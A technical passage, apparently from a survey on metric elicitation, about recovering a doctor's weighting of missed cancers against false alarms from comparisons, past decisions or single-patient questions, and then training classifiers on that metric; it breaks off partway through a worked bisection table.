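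Six of the ten subjects ended at a TN weight of 0.125 or 0.141, which are neighbouring values on the grid that five halvings produce. They may have had similar views, but the display could also explain the clustering. The website rounded all figures to whole numbers out of 100, and Hiranandani reports that some pairs then showed the same number of missed cancers but different numbers of false alarms. Anyone would choose fewer false alarms in that case, whatever their ratio. Someone who looks only at missed cancers, and uses false alarms to break ties, would therefore end at the highest threshold that misses no additional cancers after rounding. Everyone who answered this way would get the same ratio. Hiranandani recommends showing figures out of 10,000 instead, which makes such ties rarer.

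He also smoothed the staircase edge by fitting the curve of the artificial population to the 10,001 matrices. This avoids pairs with identical matrices, but a least-squares curve usually passes above some points and below others, so a few matrices on it may lie slightly outside the feasible set. Hiranandani and colleagues report the same experiment, with the same ten rows of results, as a preliminary study in the appendix to their paper on quadratic metrics. They describe the questions there as coming from a sphere inside the feasible set, but the weights are all multiples of 1/64, which fits a search over thresholds.

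### What the subjects said afterwards

In interviews after the task, every subject called missing a cancer the worse error, but none could say with confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than giving a number. This supports the method's basic idea, although an easier question does not necessarily get a more accurate answer. Ali and colleagues suggest asking future subjects for an intuitive guess anyway, to use as a baseline.

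Most subjects said they had preferred the system with fewer missed cancers, which is the simple rule in the table. Some considered the trade-off. One tried to minimise missed cancers unless there were very many false alarms, which could describe either a linear metric with a high ratio or a nonlinear metric with a limit on false alarms.

Several subjects found it hard to choose when the numbers were close, and the researchers noticed them taking longer on those pairs. Hiranandani sees this as support for the framework's noise model. The evidence is weak, because nobody timed the answers and the website didn't repeat questions to identify mistakes.

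Subjects also asked for information that a confusion matrix does not contain. Some wanted to know the stage of the cancers because their preferences would depend on it, which conflicts with the assumption that only the matrix matters. Others wanted a description of what each error would mean for a patient, including the cost, distress and side effects of treatment. This suggests that some subjects had not already decided how to weigh one kind of error against the other and had to work it out from whatever they knew about cancer.

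### Reading the charts

A subject who misreads the chart answers a different question from the one intended. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied how often lay people struggle with a standard confusion matrix. They interviewed seven people and surveyed 102, using results from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

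All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with terms such as "false positive". One interviewee knew what a positive result from a doctor meant, but couldn't tell whether "positive" here meant "high risk" or "reoffended". In the survey, 54% didn't know which way to read the table. Another 45% confused a total with one of its parts, for example by counting everyone labelled high risk when asked only about those who also reoffended. Only about 10% struggled to compare quantities.

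The researchers then designed four alternatives: a matrix with everyday labels, a tree diagram, a flow chart and a bar chart. In an online experiment, 483 people each saw one of these or the standard matrix and answered 11 factual questions. Shen and colleagues conclude that everyday labels were essential to improving understanding and that flow charts helped people most to answer correctly. This is why Ali and colleagues used labels such as "high risk" and included a flow chart. However, the experiment tested whether people could read the figures, and the researchers did not ask them which system they would prefer.

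Ali's subjects still had trouble with questions such as how likely a patient with cancer is to receive a low-risk label. The flow chart starts from the predicted label, so a reader has to combine two branches to get the total number of patients with cancer. Hiranandani suggests reversing the chart so that the left side shows the same 35 cancer patients and 65 healthy people in every question, and only the right side changes. He also suggests leaving out the bar chart, since subjects soon stopped looking at it, and perhaps showing only the two kinds of error.

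Other designers have tried different formats. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) presents an interface that can describe a model's errors to people without technical training, either in a confusion matrix or in plain text. Beauxis-Aussalet (2019) developed a simplified bar chart for end-users, called Classee, and compared it with ROC curves and confusion matrices. A clinic could let each doctor choose her format, but it should first check that she gives the same answers in every format.

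### Percentages or people

Someone who reads every figure correctly can still weigh percentages instead of numbers of people, which changes what the recovered ratio means. One of Ali's subjects asked for error rates in addition to counts.

In the bowel-screening experiment from the first section, reported in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a scan. The standard version found 85% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of healthy people. The enhanced version found 95% of cancers but correctly cleared fewer healthy people, as few as 10% in the most extreme question. Participants saw 5,000 outcomes drawn as tally marks, along with percentages.

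The median participant accepted a drop of 45 percentage points in the share of healthy people cleared in exchange for a 10-point rise in the share of cancers found. For a 10-point rise in the share of polyps found, the median accepted drop was 15 points, a third as large. In numbers of people, these trade-offs amount to the 2,250 false positives per extra cancer quoted earlier and about 4.5 per extra polyp. (The published figure of six per polyp applies the drop to everyone, including people who have polyps.) Most of the 500-fold difference between the cancer and polyp rates comes from prevalence, since only 0.2% of those screened have cancer, while 25% have polyps.

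Ali's results look similar to Boone's in percentage points, but the two differ by a factor of more than 300 in false positives per cancer. With 35% cancers in Ali's data, a ratio of seven means accepting a drop of about 3.8 points in the share of healthy people cleared for each one-point rise in the share of cancers found. Boone's participants accepted a drop of 4.5 points. The tasks and participants were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

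If people do weigh percentages, however, the ratio m₁₁/m₀₀ is not a fixed property of the oracle. Someone who always gives up b points on healthy people for one point on cancers has a ratio of

m₁₁/m₀₀ = b·(1 − ζ)/ζ,

which changes with the prevalence ζ. A clinic that learned her ratio from data with 35% cancers could not use it for screening a population with 0.2%. To find out which kind of oracle it has, the clinic could ask the same doctor about two populations with different prevalence.

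Boone's study also could not measure an exchange rate for some people. For cancer, 30 of the 122 participants in the analysis chose the enhanced scan no matter how many false alarms it raised. All but three were patients. They may have had a ratio above 4,250, the highest the study offered, or they may have refused to trade cancers for false alarms at all. A search for a linear metric can't distinguish these cases and would report the highest ratio that its tolerance allows.

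Some of these preferences changed within minutes. When participants accepted even the worst false-alarm rate, the program showed them extra slides about the harms of unnecessary colonoscopies. Of the 47 people who had refused any trade-off when the question was about cancer, 16 then accepted one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed metric before the first question. A search started before the slides could have returned a different answer than one started after, and neither search would have shown an error.

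Experimenters in this field work hard to explain the task. Boone's team interviewed the patients in person, and three of the 75 still could not complete it. People in a pilot had got confused when they had to consider cancers and polyps together, so the final version asked about them separately. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, an online survey from 2020–21, taught participants what true-positive and true-negative rates mean and gave them quizzes with feedback before asking for preferences. The multiclass and fairness methods would need much more explanation, because their questions change several error rates at once.

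### Showing cases instead of a matrix

Lopes de Souza and colleagues expect non-experts to find real cases easier to compare than proportions. Their method measures how much imprecision a user will accept from a set-valued classifier, which might label a photograph "shirt or coat" when its prediction is uncertain. A larger set is more likely to include the right class but gives the user less information.

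They assume that a set of n classes is worth

(θ + (1 − θ)/n)/n

if it includes the right class, and nothing if it does not. A correct single answer is worth 1 whatever the value of θ. A correct pair is worth (1 + θ)/4, which is one half when θ = 1 and as much as a single answer when θ = 3. The search looks for the user's θ between these limits.

To halve the interval, the first question has to separate values of θ below 2 from values above 2. Suppose a precise classifier gives the right single answer in 80% of cases, and a more cautious one gives the right single answer in 65% and a correct pair in 20%. At θ = 2, a correct pair is worth 0.75, so the cautious classifier scores 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80, the same as the precise one. If the user prefers the cautious classifier, her θ is above 2, and if she prefers the precise one, it is below 2.

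One can ask the same question using four real cases. The precise classifier is right in three of them and wrong in the fourth, while the cautious one gives a pair that includes the right class in all four. At θ = 2 the precise classifier scores 3 and the cautious one scores 4 × 0.75 = 3, so they tie again.

To build such a set, the program picks cases at random and keeps each one that brings the point of indifference closer to the target. It stops when the difference is below 0.05. On six datasets, it needed 4 to 12 cases per round. Over the five reported rounds, a user would have to look at 32 to 42 cases and give five answers. The only user so far was a program with θ set to 1.4, so the experiment shows that suitable cases exist, but not that people can judge them. Lopes de Souza and colleagues call a study with real users the obvious next step.

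Real cases could also make people consider things that the utility function ignores. The researchers give the example of a photograph of a car. A user may prefer a set of three kinds of vehicle, including the car, to a pair consisting of a car and an animal, although the formula scores the pair higher. She may also prefer a wrong set to a wrong single answer, because she can tell from the set that the classifier was unsure, but the formula scores both zero. With a matrix, she would see neither the animal nor this sign of uncertainty, so her answers would fit the formula better but might reflect her preferences less well.

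The method also does not transfer easily to screening. A clinic could test a ratio of nine by showing a doctor one missed cancer and nine false alarms, but testing a ratio of 2,250 would take 2,251 cases.

### The same question on another day

Neither Ali nor Lopes de Souza tested whether people give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this for a different kind of choice in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. There were up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features changed to make the pairs harder to recognise.

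In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs this fell to between 86% and 88%, and individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five people answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Accidental selections are an unlikely cause, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste is also unlikely. On one controversial pair, for example, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an unusual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one.

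Boerstler and colleagues then estimated how each person weighed the features and calculated a score for every patient. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. This supports the idea that people make mistakes mostly on close calls. However, the scores come partly from the same answers, and someone who keeps changing her mind about a pair will get similar scores for both patients. Consistency also rose gradually with the difference in scores, which fits the Bradley–Terry model better than the framework's noise model.

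The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, which is closer to what metric elicitation does. They compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients:

| Logistic regressions compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 82.7% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 77.7% |
| An artificial participant with a fixed rule, different sessions | 89.3% |

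The artificial participant shows how much the 60-question limit alone makes the models vary. Real people's models varied by about seven points more, so some people probably changed how they decided. The comparison with different people makes individuals look more alike than they are, since those models use more data and contain less noise. Still, treating a model elicited in a single session as a person's permanent view may overstate its precision.

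Choosing a patient differs from choosing a classifier, and feelings about individual patients may fluctuate more than views about error rates. But an adaptive search asks many of its questions about close calls, where these participants were least consistent, and it asks each question only once. If a doctor's ratio shifts during the session, the search may not recover, just as it may not after a random mistake.

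A clinic could repeat the elicitation after a week and compare the two ratios. With the one-comparison search, this would take ten answers instead of five. If the ratios differed, the clinic would also need to know why. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about kidney allocation in which the interviewer first asks which features of a patient should matter. The interviewer then picks two features that the participant called relevant, constructs a pair of patients in which each feature favours a different patient, and asks the participant to explain the choice. Similar interviews about screening could show whether a doctor is weighing errors against each other, applying a limit, or thinking about something that the matrix leaves out.

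## Learning the metric from past decisions instead

A clinic's records may already contain evidence of a doctor's metric, because she chooses which error to risk each time she recalls a patient or sends one home. Inverse decision theory uses these decisions and the patients' probabilities of disease to infer the costs that would make the decisions optimal. For example, if a doctor recalled a patient with a 12% risk of cancer and sent home another with an 8% risk, her threshold lies between 8% and 12%, and her ratio m₁₁/m₀₀ lies between 7.3 and 11.5.

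### Working backwards from a screening procedure

In *Inverse decision theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) proposed the approach for medical decisions in which researchers can estimate the probabilities but find it hard to quantify the losses. They applied it to precancerous lesions of the cervix. In the standard procedure, a positive Pap smear leads to a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), a positive colposcopy to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy to treatment.

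Swartz and colleagues assumed that the standard procedure was optimal and worked out which costs would make it so. The expected cost of any procedure is a weighted sum of the unknown costs, and the accuracy of the tests determines the weights. If the standard procedure is optimal, its expected cost is no higher than that of any alternative, so each alternative gives a linear inequality that the unknown costs must satisfy. Together, these inequalities enclose a region of possible costs.

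In an earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and from a sample of 624 women. They found that treating women straight after a positive colposcopy is better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy, so anyone who defends the biopsy must think the loss is at least that large. They also found that the cost–benefit ratio is at least 0.0862. If this means the cost of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a case found, the standard procedure suits only people who would accept at most 11.6 false alarms per case.

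The method yields a range of ratios, not a single one, because a fixed procedure reveals only a few choices. With the three-result scan described earlier, for example, recalling only the high-risk and medium-risk groups is consistent with any ratio between 5.7 and 69, however many decisions an analyst sees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies an agent who can keep paying for measurements before choosing between two hypotheses. An analyst who observes this agent in several environments also recovers only a set of possible error costs.

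Swartz and colleagues concluded in 2006 that the evidence supports the standard procedure. This conclusion does not follow from the inequalities alone, because they assume the procedure is optimal. Someone also has to judge whether the costs inside the region are plausible.

### What a single decision reveals

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows how many decisions an analyst needs to observe when the decision-maker judges each case individually. In its main example, an emergency doctor decides which patients to treat for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient costs c, failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c, and correct decisions cost nothing. Any costs for the four possible outcomes reduce to this form, as long as errors cost more than correct decisions. With these costs, c is also the doctor's threshold on η(x), the same threshold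 that was written earlier as m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀).

To estimate c, the analyst calculates η(x) for every past patient and picks any value that has all the treated patients at or above it and all the untreated ones below. Only the treated patient with the lowest risk and the untreated patient with the highest risk limit this choice. The decision to treat a patient with a 90% risk reveals almost nothing about c, since any doctor with a threshold below 90% would have treated him. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that in simple choices between monitoring a patient and treating her aggressively, a doctor needs to know only whether the risk is above the threshold, not its exact size. The doctor's decision therefore reveals only which side of the threshold the patient's risk is on.

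The estimate is certain to be within ε of c if the records include at least one patient whose risk is up to ε above c and one whose risk is up to ε below it. Suppose each of these two bands contains a share p_c·ε of all patients, where p_c is the density of risks around the threshold. The probability that m random patients all miss a given band is

(1 − p_c·ε)^m ≤ e^(−m·p_c·ε).

With two bands, the chance of failure is at most twice this. Setting it equal to δ gives the number of decisions that Laidlaw and Russell prove sufficient:

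m = ln(2/δ)/(p_c·ε).

If every risk is either 0 or 1, both bands are empty. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine him, so we can't learn from the decision how a government weighs public health against freedom of movement. If he has symptoms but no test result, governments with different priorities may decide differently. Comparisons have the same limitation, since every doctor would prefer a perfect classifier to any other.

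### Locating a threshold within 0.05

Suppose the clinic wants to know a doctor's threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1 and the formula gives ln(40)/0.05, which rounds up to 74 decisions. (Without the exponential approximation, 72 are enough.) If only one patient in 400 falls into each band, p_c is 0.05 and the number rises to 1,476.

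A test that separates sick from healthy people well can easily leave few patients near the threshold. With a = 50 in the artificial population from the earlier sections, about one case in 500 falls into each band around a threshold of 50%, so the clinic would need about 1,840 decisions.

The five-point search halves the range of possible thresholds in each round, however few patients are near the threshold, provided that the edge of the feasible set has no gaps and the doctor makes no mistakes. After five rounds and 20 comparisons, the remaining range is 0.031 wide. The last column applies to any method that halves the range with each answer:

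| Tolerance for the threshold | Random decisions, p_c = 1 | Random decisions, p_c = 0.05 | Comparisons in the five-point search | Answers with one per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | 1,476 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 369 | 7,378 | 28 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 3,689 | 73,778 | 40 | 10 |

All these figures require every remaining candidate to be within the tolerance. An analyst who takes the midpoint between the last untreated and the first treated patient can do better, because the errors on the two sides partly cancel. With evenly spread risks, about 30 random decisions are then enough for 95% confidence at a tolerance of 0.05. The midpoint also saves one round of the five-point search, leaving 16 comparisons.

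Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions any method needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(p_c·ε). However, their lower bound for a density of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05 is six decisions, so the number that is always sufficient may be up to 13 times higher than necessary.

As with angles, a fixed tolerance such as 0.05 is too coarse for a doctor whose threshold is well below 1%. But the number of decisions needed depends on how many patients fall into the bands around the threshold, not on how wide the bands are. Suppose 10% of the people screened have a risk between half the threshold and the threshold, and another 10% between the threshold and twice that. Then 37 random decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within a factor of two. Estimating such small risks accurately is harder.

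### Asking about one patient at a time

The clinic can also choose the cases itself. It might ask, "Would you recall a patient with a 30% risk of cancer?" If the doctor says yes, her threshold is at most 30% and her ratio is at least 2.3. The next question then asks about a risk in the middle of the remaining range. For a doctor with a ratio of nine, and so a threshold of 10%, the answers are:

| Risk in the question | Her answer | Thresholds still possible |
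|---|---|---|
| 50% | recall | 0 to 50% |
| 25% | recall | 0 to 25% |
| 12.5% | recall | 0 to 12.5% |
| 6.25% | do not recall | 6.25% to 12.5% |
| 9.4% | do not recall | 9.4% to 12.5% |

Five answers place her ratio between 7 and 9.7.

This is closely related to comparing two classifiers. Recalling another 100 people who each have a 10% risk finds ten more cancers and raises 90 more false alarms, which is the difference between classifiers A and B in the screening example. A question about one patient with a 10% risk therefore tests the same ratio of nine, if the doctor's metric is linear. The clinic needs neither a dataset nor an estimate of η(x), because it states the risk in the question.

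These questions locate what medical decision analysis calls the threshold probability, the risk at which a doctor is indifferent between two courses of action, such as treating and not treating. Researchers can measure such indifference in several ways. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble on a better or worse one. In the time trade-off, she says how many years of life she would give up for better health. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* describes both methods as slow and mentally demanding, and says they can produce biased estimates. It describes rating scales, such as a line on which people mark their answer, as easier. A yes-or-no question about one patient also avoids asking the doctor for a number.

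Some researchers compare a threshold clinicians state with one derived from other answers. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a literature review, found only five articles that estimated the threshold for treating tuberculosis. Two of them, which involved clinicians from Rwanda, Ecuador, Laos and Nepal, used an intuitive threshold and also calculated weights, once from the clinicians' own probabilities and once from published ones. A clinic could likewise check whether a doctor's answers about single patients agree with her comparisons of classifiers.

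Invented cases can lie outside a doctor's experience. *How do physicians decide to treat* presented 41 participants, almost all of them practising physicians, with one case of pulmonary embolism and one of acute myeloid leukaemia. Most considered both cases realistic, but only 16 had treated the leukaemia, compared with 38 who had treated pulmonary embolism.

The clinic can describe a patient in full instead of stating the risk, but it then needs to know the true risk to interpret the answer. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* gave general practitioners written cases based on published diagnostic scores. The probabilities came from hospital studies, where serious disease is more common than in general practice, so the calculated thresholds for testing were almost certainly too high. Even the lowest scores for appendicitis corresponded to a probability of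 almost 40%. If a doctor thinks the risk is much lower than that, an analyst who uses the published figure will misjudge the doctor's ratio, as happens with a miscalibrated model in the five-point search.

### Doctors who overlook information

Past decisions raise a similar problem when the doctor did not use the full record. Suppose the full record puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 40%, but a hurried doctor looks only at his blood pressure and heart rate, which suggest 8%. If her threshold is 10%, she sends him home, and an analyst who uses the full record will conclude that her threshold is above 40%.

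Laidlaw and Russell show that the analyst can correct for this by finding out which readings the doctor uses. The analyst then recalculates every patient's risk from those readings alone and finds the threshold as before. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, except that p_c now refers to the recalculated risks.

If the analyst has only a list of ways the doctor might decide, the analyst must infer both her method and her threshold from the records. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions sufficient for this grows as d/(p_c·ε²) for small ε, ignoring logarithms, where d measures how flexible the candidate rules are. Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times as many decisions instead of twice as many, and they prove that some problems require this faster growth. If the doctor uses only a few of the available readings, the sufficient number of decisions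 grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings available.

This result also needs a smoothness condition. If a rule based on the wrong readings almost matches the doctor's decisions, some rule based on those readings must also almost match the decisions she would make if her costs were slightly different. Without this condition, an analyst may be unable to identify the threshold at all.

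Both results assume that the doctor makes the best possible use of whatever she looks at, and they can fail if she is only nearly optimal. When few patients are near the threshold, a wrong threshold makes her decisions only slightly worse, so doctors who weigh errors in clearly different ways can follow the same rule and all come close to their own optimum. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of decisions is enough to tell such doctors apart.

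Random slips are another difficulty. If a doctor once treated a patient with a 3% risk and sent home a patient with a 40% risk, no threshold fits both decisions. The analyst can instead fit a curve for the probability of treatment at each level of risk. Suppose risks are spread evenly, the doctor's threshold is 50%, and she treats 88% of patients whose risk is ten points above it and 12% of those ten points below. If the analyst fits a logistic curve of known steepness, about 77 decisions are enough to estimate her threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, hardly more than for a doctor who never slips. But estimating it to within 0.01 requires about 1,920 decisions, compared with 369 for a doctor who never slips.

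### Unusual costs or mistaken beliefs

A doctor who overestimates risks makes the same decisions as one who fears missed cancers more. Suppose she believes that every patient's odds of cancer are k times the true odds. She recalls a patient when

k × (true odds) ≥ m₀₀/m₁₁,

so an analyst who knows the true odds will estimate her ratio as k·m₁₁/m₀₀. If she doubles all the odds and has a ratio of nine, she recalls patients from a true risk of 5.3%, exactly as a doctor with correct beliefs and a ratio of 18 would. More decisions do not help, because the two doctors never decide differently.

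*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) treats such gaps between subjective and objective probabilities as a form of bounded rationality. But a belief that differs from the analyst's estimate need not be wrong. The same paper points out that women may judge their risk of breast cancer by private information that treatment guidelines don't use. A doctor may likewise notice something she doesn't write down. Suppose a group of patients has an 8% risk according to the records, but she can see that half have a 2% risk and half a 14% risk. If her threshold is 10%, she recalls only the second half, and to the analyst she appears to treat identical patients differently.

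Her decisions may also follow from something other than her view of the two errors:

- The clinic may have only 170 appointments for further tests. If the doctor fills them with the 170 patients at highest risk, the cut-off depends on the number of appointments. The analyst can conclude only that her own threshold is no higher than that cut-off.
- She may fear being sued over a missed cancer. If she recalls patients with a 3% risk for this reason, her decisions imply a ratio of at least 32, even if she thinks that so many recalls harm patients.
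- She may simply follow a guideline or do what her department has always done, in which case the analyst learns the department's threshold.

The outcome data can also mislead. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the analyst knows the true distribution of cases, which they acknowledge is rare in practice. If the clinic never finds out about cancers in the patients it sends home, a model trained on its records will underestimate low risks. Some recalled patients will then seem safer than they were, and the analyst will overestimate the doctor's ratio.

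### Recording beliefs along with decisions

To separate costs from beliefs, an analyst can also ask the decision-maker for her probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this with large language models as the decision-makers in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They calculated which costs best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities. Their statistical model allows for some inconsistency, as the Bradley–Terry model does, and determines only the ratios of the costs.

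The option to defer lets us recover a second ratio. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed case a loss of 9 and a deferral a loss of 0.5. Ruling out the disease has the lowest expected loss when the risk is below 5.6%, diagnosing it does when the risk is above 50%, and deferring does in between. The lower threshold gives the loss from deferring relative to a missed case, and the upper threshold gives it relative to a false alarm.

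Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on four diagnosis problems. The models' decisions were mostly but not fully consistent with a fixed set of costs. All three models struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions, and costs inferred from those decisions matched their behaviour much better than the costs they stated. Answering a comparison query does not require describing costs, so the finding is not direct evidence against metric elicitation.

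An analyst who uses probabilities stated separately from the decisions assumes that the decision-maker acts on those same probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this on smaller language models with 200 cases from 20 datasets. They first asked for each probability five times without mentioning a decision and averaged the answers. Then they presented the same evidence with the penalty for each error and asked for both a probability and an action. Before special training, the models changed their probabilities once they saw the penalties, and chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they gave.

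In one of the test cases, a university decides whether to offer a student academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support when the risk of dropout is above 9.1%. Suppose a model estimates the risk at 8% when given only the evidence, but at 12% when also given the costs, and therefore recommends support. An analyst who uses the first estimate will infer a cost ratio of at least 11.5, although the model correctly applied a ratio of ten to its second estimate. A doctor's estimates might shift in the same way when she thinks about a missed cancer, so it is worth asking for her estimates both before and after she decides.

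The same confusion can mislead analysts who look for discrimination in past decisions. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group, such as patients with and without insurance. Unequal thresholds would suggest that the doctor weighs the same errors differently in the two groups. This approach can detect extra concern for one group, which the fairness metrics in the earlier sections cannot represent. But if the doctor doubles the odds only for uninsured patients, her threshold will appear to be 5.3% for them and 10% for everyone else, even though she cares equally about errors in both groups.

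### When to use records and when to ask

Using past decisions takes no extra time from the expert. With two classes, this saves only a little over three minutes, assuming 20 comparisons at ten seconds each. The saving could be much larger for a classifier with ten classes, where the published search needs 5,696 comparisons. Laidlaw and Russell analyse only decisions between two options, though they argue that choices among more options can be reduced to pairs.

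A better reason to use records is that the doctor made those decisions about real patients. Laidlaw and Russell warn that comparisons may suffer from the description–experience gap: people choose differently when they read about risks than when they have experienced them. Records are also the right source if a hospital wants to know whether its doctors follow a guideline on the trade-off between errors, or if the doctor is no longer available. Records are most reliable when the doctor decided case by case, had enough appointments and saw many patients near her threshold, and when the clinic later learned which patients were sick.

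Asking the doctor is better if those conditions fail, or if the clinic wants to know how she thinks it should weigh errors in future. Questions about single patients suit a doctor with a linear metric, especially when the clinic lacks the good estimate of η(x) that the five-point search needs. But a doctor may also care about totals, for example because she minds the tenth missed cancer more than the first or worries about a gap between women and men. Only comparisons between whole classifiers can show this, because a question about one patient doesn't include those totals.

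A clinic can also use its records first and ask questions afterwards. Suppose it has 200 past decisions and risks are as sparse around the threshold as in the second case above, with p_c = 0.05. The gap between the highest-risk patient sent home and the lowest-risk patient recalled will then be about 0.2 wide on average. Two questions about single patients reduce the gap to 0.05, which would take more than a thousand decisions using the records alone. The clinic should also ask a question at each end of the gap, because the search works only if the records place the threshold in the right range.

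Suppose the doctor's past decisions imply a ratio of 18, but her answers imply nine. To find out why, the clinic could give her a sample of old cases and ask her to estimate each patient's risk. If her estimates are about twice the true odds, mistaken beliefs explain the difference, and a classifier built with a ratio of nine would serve her aims better than one that imitates her decisions. If her estimates are accurate, she may have been responding to something else in the clinic, or she may weigh errors differently when a real patient is in front of her.

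## Training a classifier on the recovered metric

When the five-point search ends for a doctor with a linear metric, the clinic already has the classifier she likes best for its patients. For a ratio of nine, that classifier has a threshold of 10%. If the clinic only wants to screen the same population with the same model, it can use that classifier without writing down her metric.

The clinic can use the recovered metric to judge a new scan without asking the doctor again. Suppose a supplier offers a scan that finds 88 cancers per 1,000 people with 120 false alarms, while classifier A finds 80 with 90. The new scan raises 30 more false alarms for eight more cancers, or 3.75 per extra cancer, so a doctor with a ratio of nine would prefer it. Hiranandani mentions this use in his thesis, along with training future classifiers. The clinic can also use the metric to adjust a classifier for different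 patients.

### When cancer becomes rarer

Suppose the clinic starts to screen younger people, of whom 1% have cancer instead of 10%. Assume that sick people look the same to the scan in both age groups, and that healthy people do too. Classifiers A and B then keep their true-positive and false-positive rates, but their results per 1,000 people change:

| Prevalence | A: cancers found, false alarms | B: cancers found, false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra cancer |
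|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80, 90 | 90, 180 | 9 |
| 1% | 8, 99 | 9, 198 | 99 |

A doctor with a ratio of nine is indifferent between the classifiers in the first row and clearly prefers A in the second. Weights of 9 on TP and 1 on TN reproduce both preferences, because TP and TN are shares of the whole population.

Weights on predictive rates do not carry over in this way, because each rate is a proportion of its own class. Weights of a₁ on the true-positive rate and a₀ on the true-negative rate imply a ratio m₁₁/m₀₀ of (a₁/a₀)·(1 − ζ)/ζ, where ζ is the proportion of positives in the population.

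At a prevalence of 10%, her ratio of nine corresponds to equal weights on the two rates. If the clinic keeps equal weights when prevalence is 1%, it will act on a ratio of 99 and treat A and B as equally good. To keep the ratio at nine, it must reduce a₁/a₀ to 1/11.

Keeping the old classifier leads to the same mistake. The odds of cancer are 1 to 9 in the old population and 1 to 99 in the new one, so each person's odds are one-eleventh of what the old model estimates. A young person with a score of 10% has a real risk of 1%. To flag people from a real risk of 10%, the clinic must raise the cut-off on the old scores to 55%. The classifier from the search is therefore wrong for the new patients, even if the doctor's metric has not changed.

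The two-class and multiclass methods of Hiranandani and colleagues put the weights on shares, as does the method of Bhateja and colleagues. The fairness method of Hiranandani and colleagues and the quadratic method put them on predictive rates. A clinic that reuses a fairness metric elsewhere can rescale the error weights with the formula above, but it has no such rule for the gap weights. It can't tell from answers at one prevalence whether the doctor objects to a ten-point gap as a percentage or to the number of women it affects.

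Linear-fractional metrics also need care because the constant q₀ in the denominator depends on prevalence. For F½, q₀ is 0.50 when half the population is positive, 0.74 at 10% prevalence and 0.79 at 1%. The clinic should therefore store the rewards for correct answers and the penalties for errors, and recompute q₀ for each population.

It can't reuse the threshold either. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best classifier for such a metric is also best for some linear metric, but that linear metric's weights depend on the population. For F1, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1. It is about 43% on the artificial population with a = 5, where the highest F1 is 0.865, and 25% on a population where the highest F1 is 0.5.

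### A training method for each family

For a linear metric, training requires only a good estimate of the class probabilities. The best classifier gives each case the label with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, a 30% chance of a polyp and a 60% chance of being healthy, and the clinic has recovered these costs:

| True class | Label "cancer" | Label "polyp" | Label "healthy" |
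|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (10%) | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Polyp (30%) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Healthy (60%) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected cost | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The best label is "polyp", although the patient is most likely healthy. With two classes, the same rule reduces to a threshold.

For other metrics with two classes, the clinic can try every threshold and keep the one with the best score. With n classes there can be up to n² costs, so trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Narasimhan and colleagues instead solve a series of linear problems like the one above, using the result of each one to choose the costs for the next.

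For linear-fractional metrics they use bisection, which asks whether any classifier can reach a given score. An F1 of γ is achievable if some classifier makes 2·TP − γ·(ζ + share flagged) at least zero. This expression is linear, and flagging everyone with η(x) of at least γ/2 maximises it. On the artificial population, the first four rounds go as follows:

| Score tested | Threshold | F1 of that classifier | Range for the best F1 |
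|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.850 | 0.500 to 1 |
| 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.863 | 0.750 to 1 |
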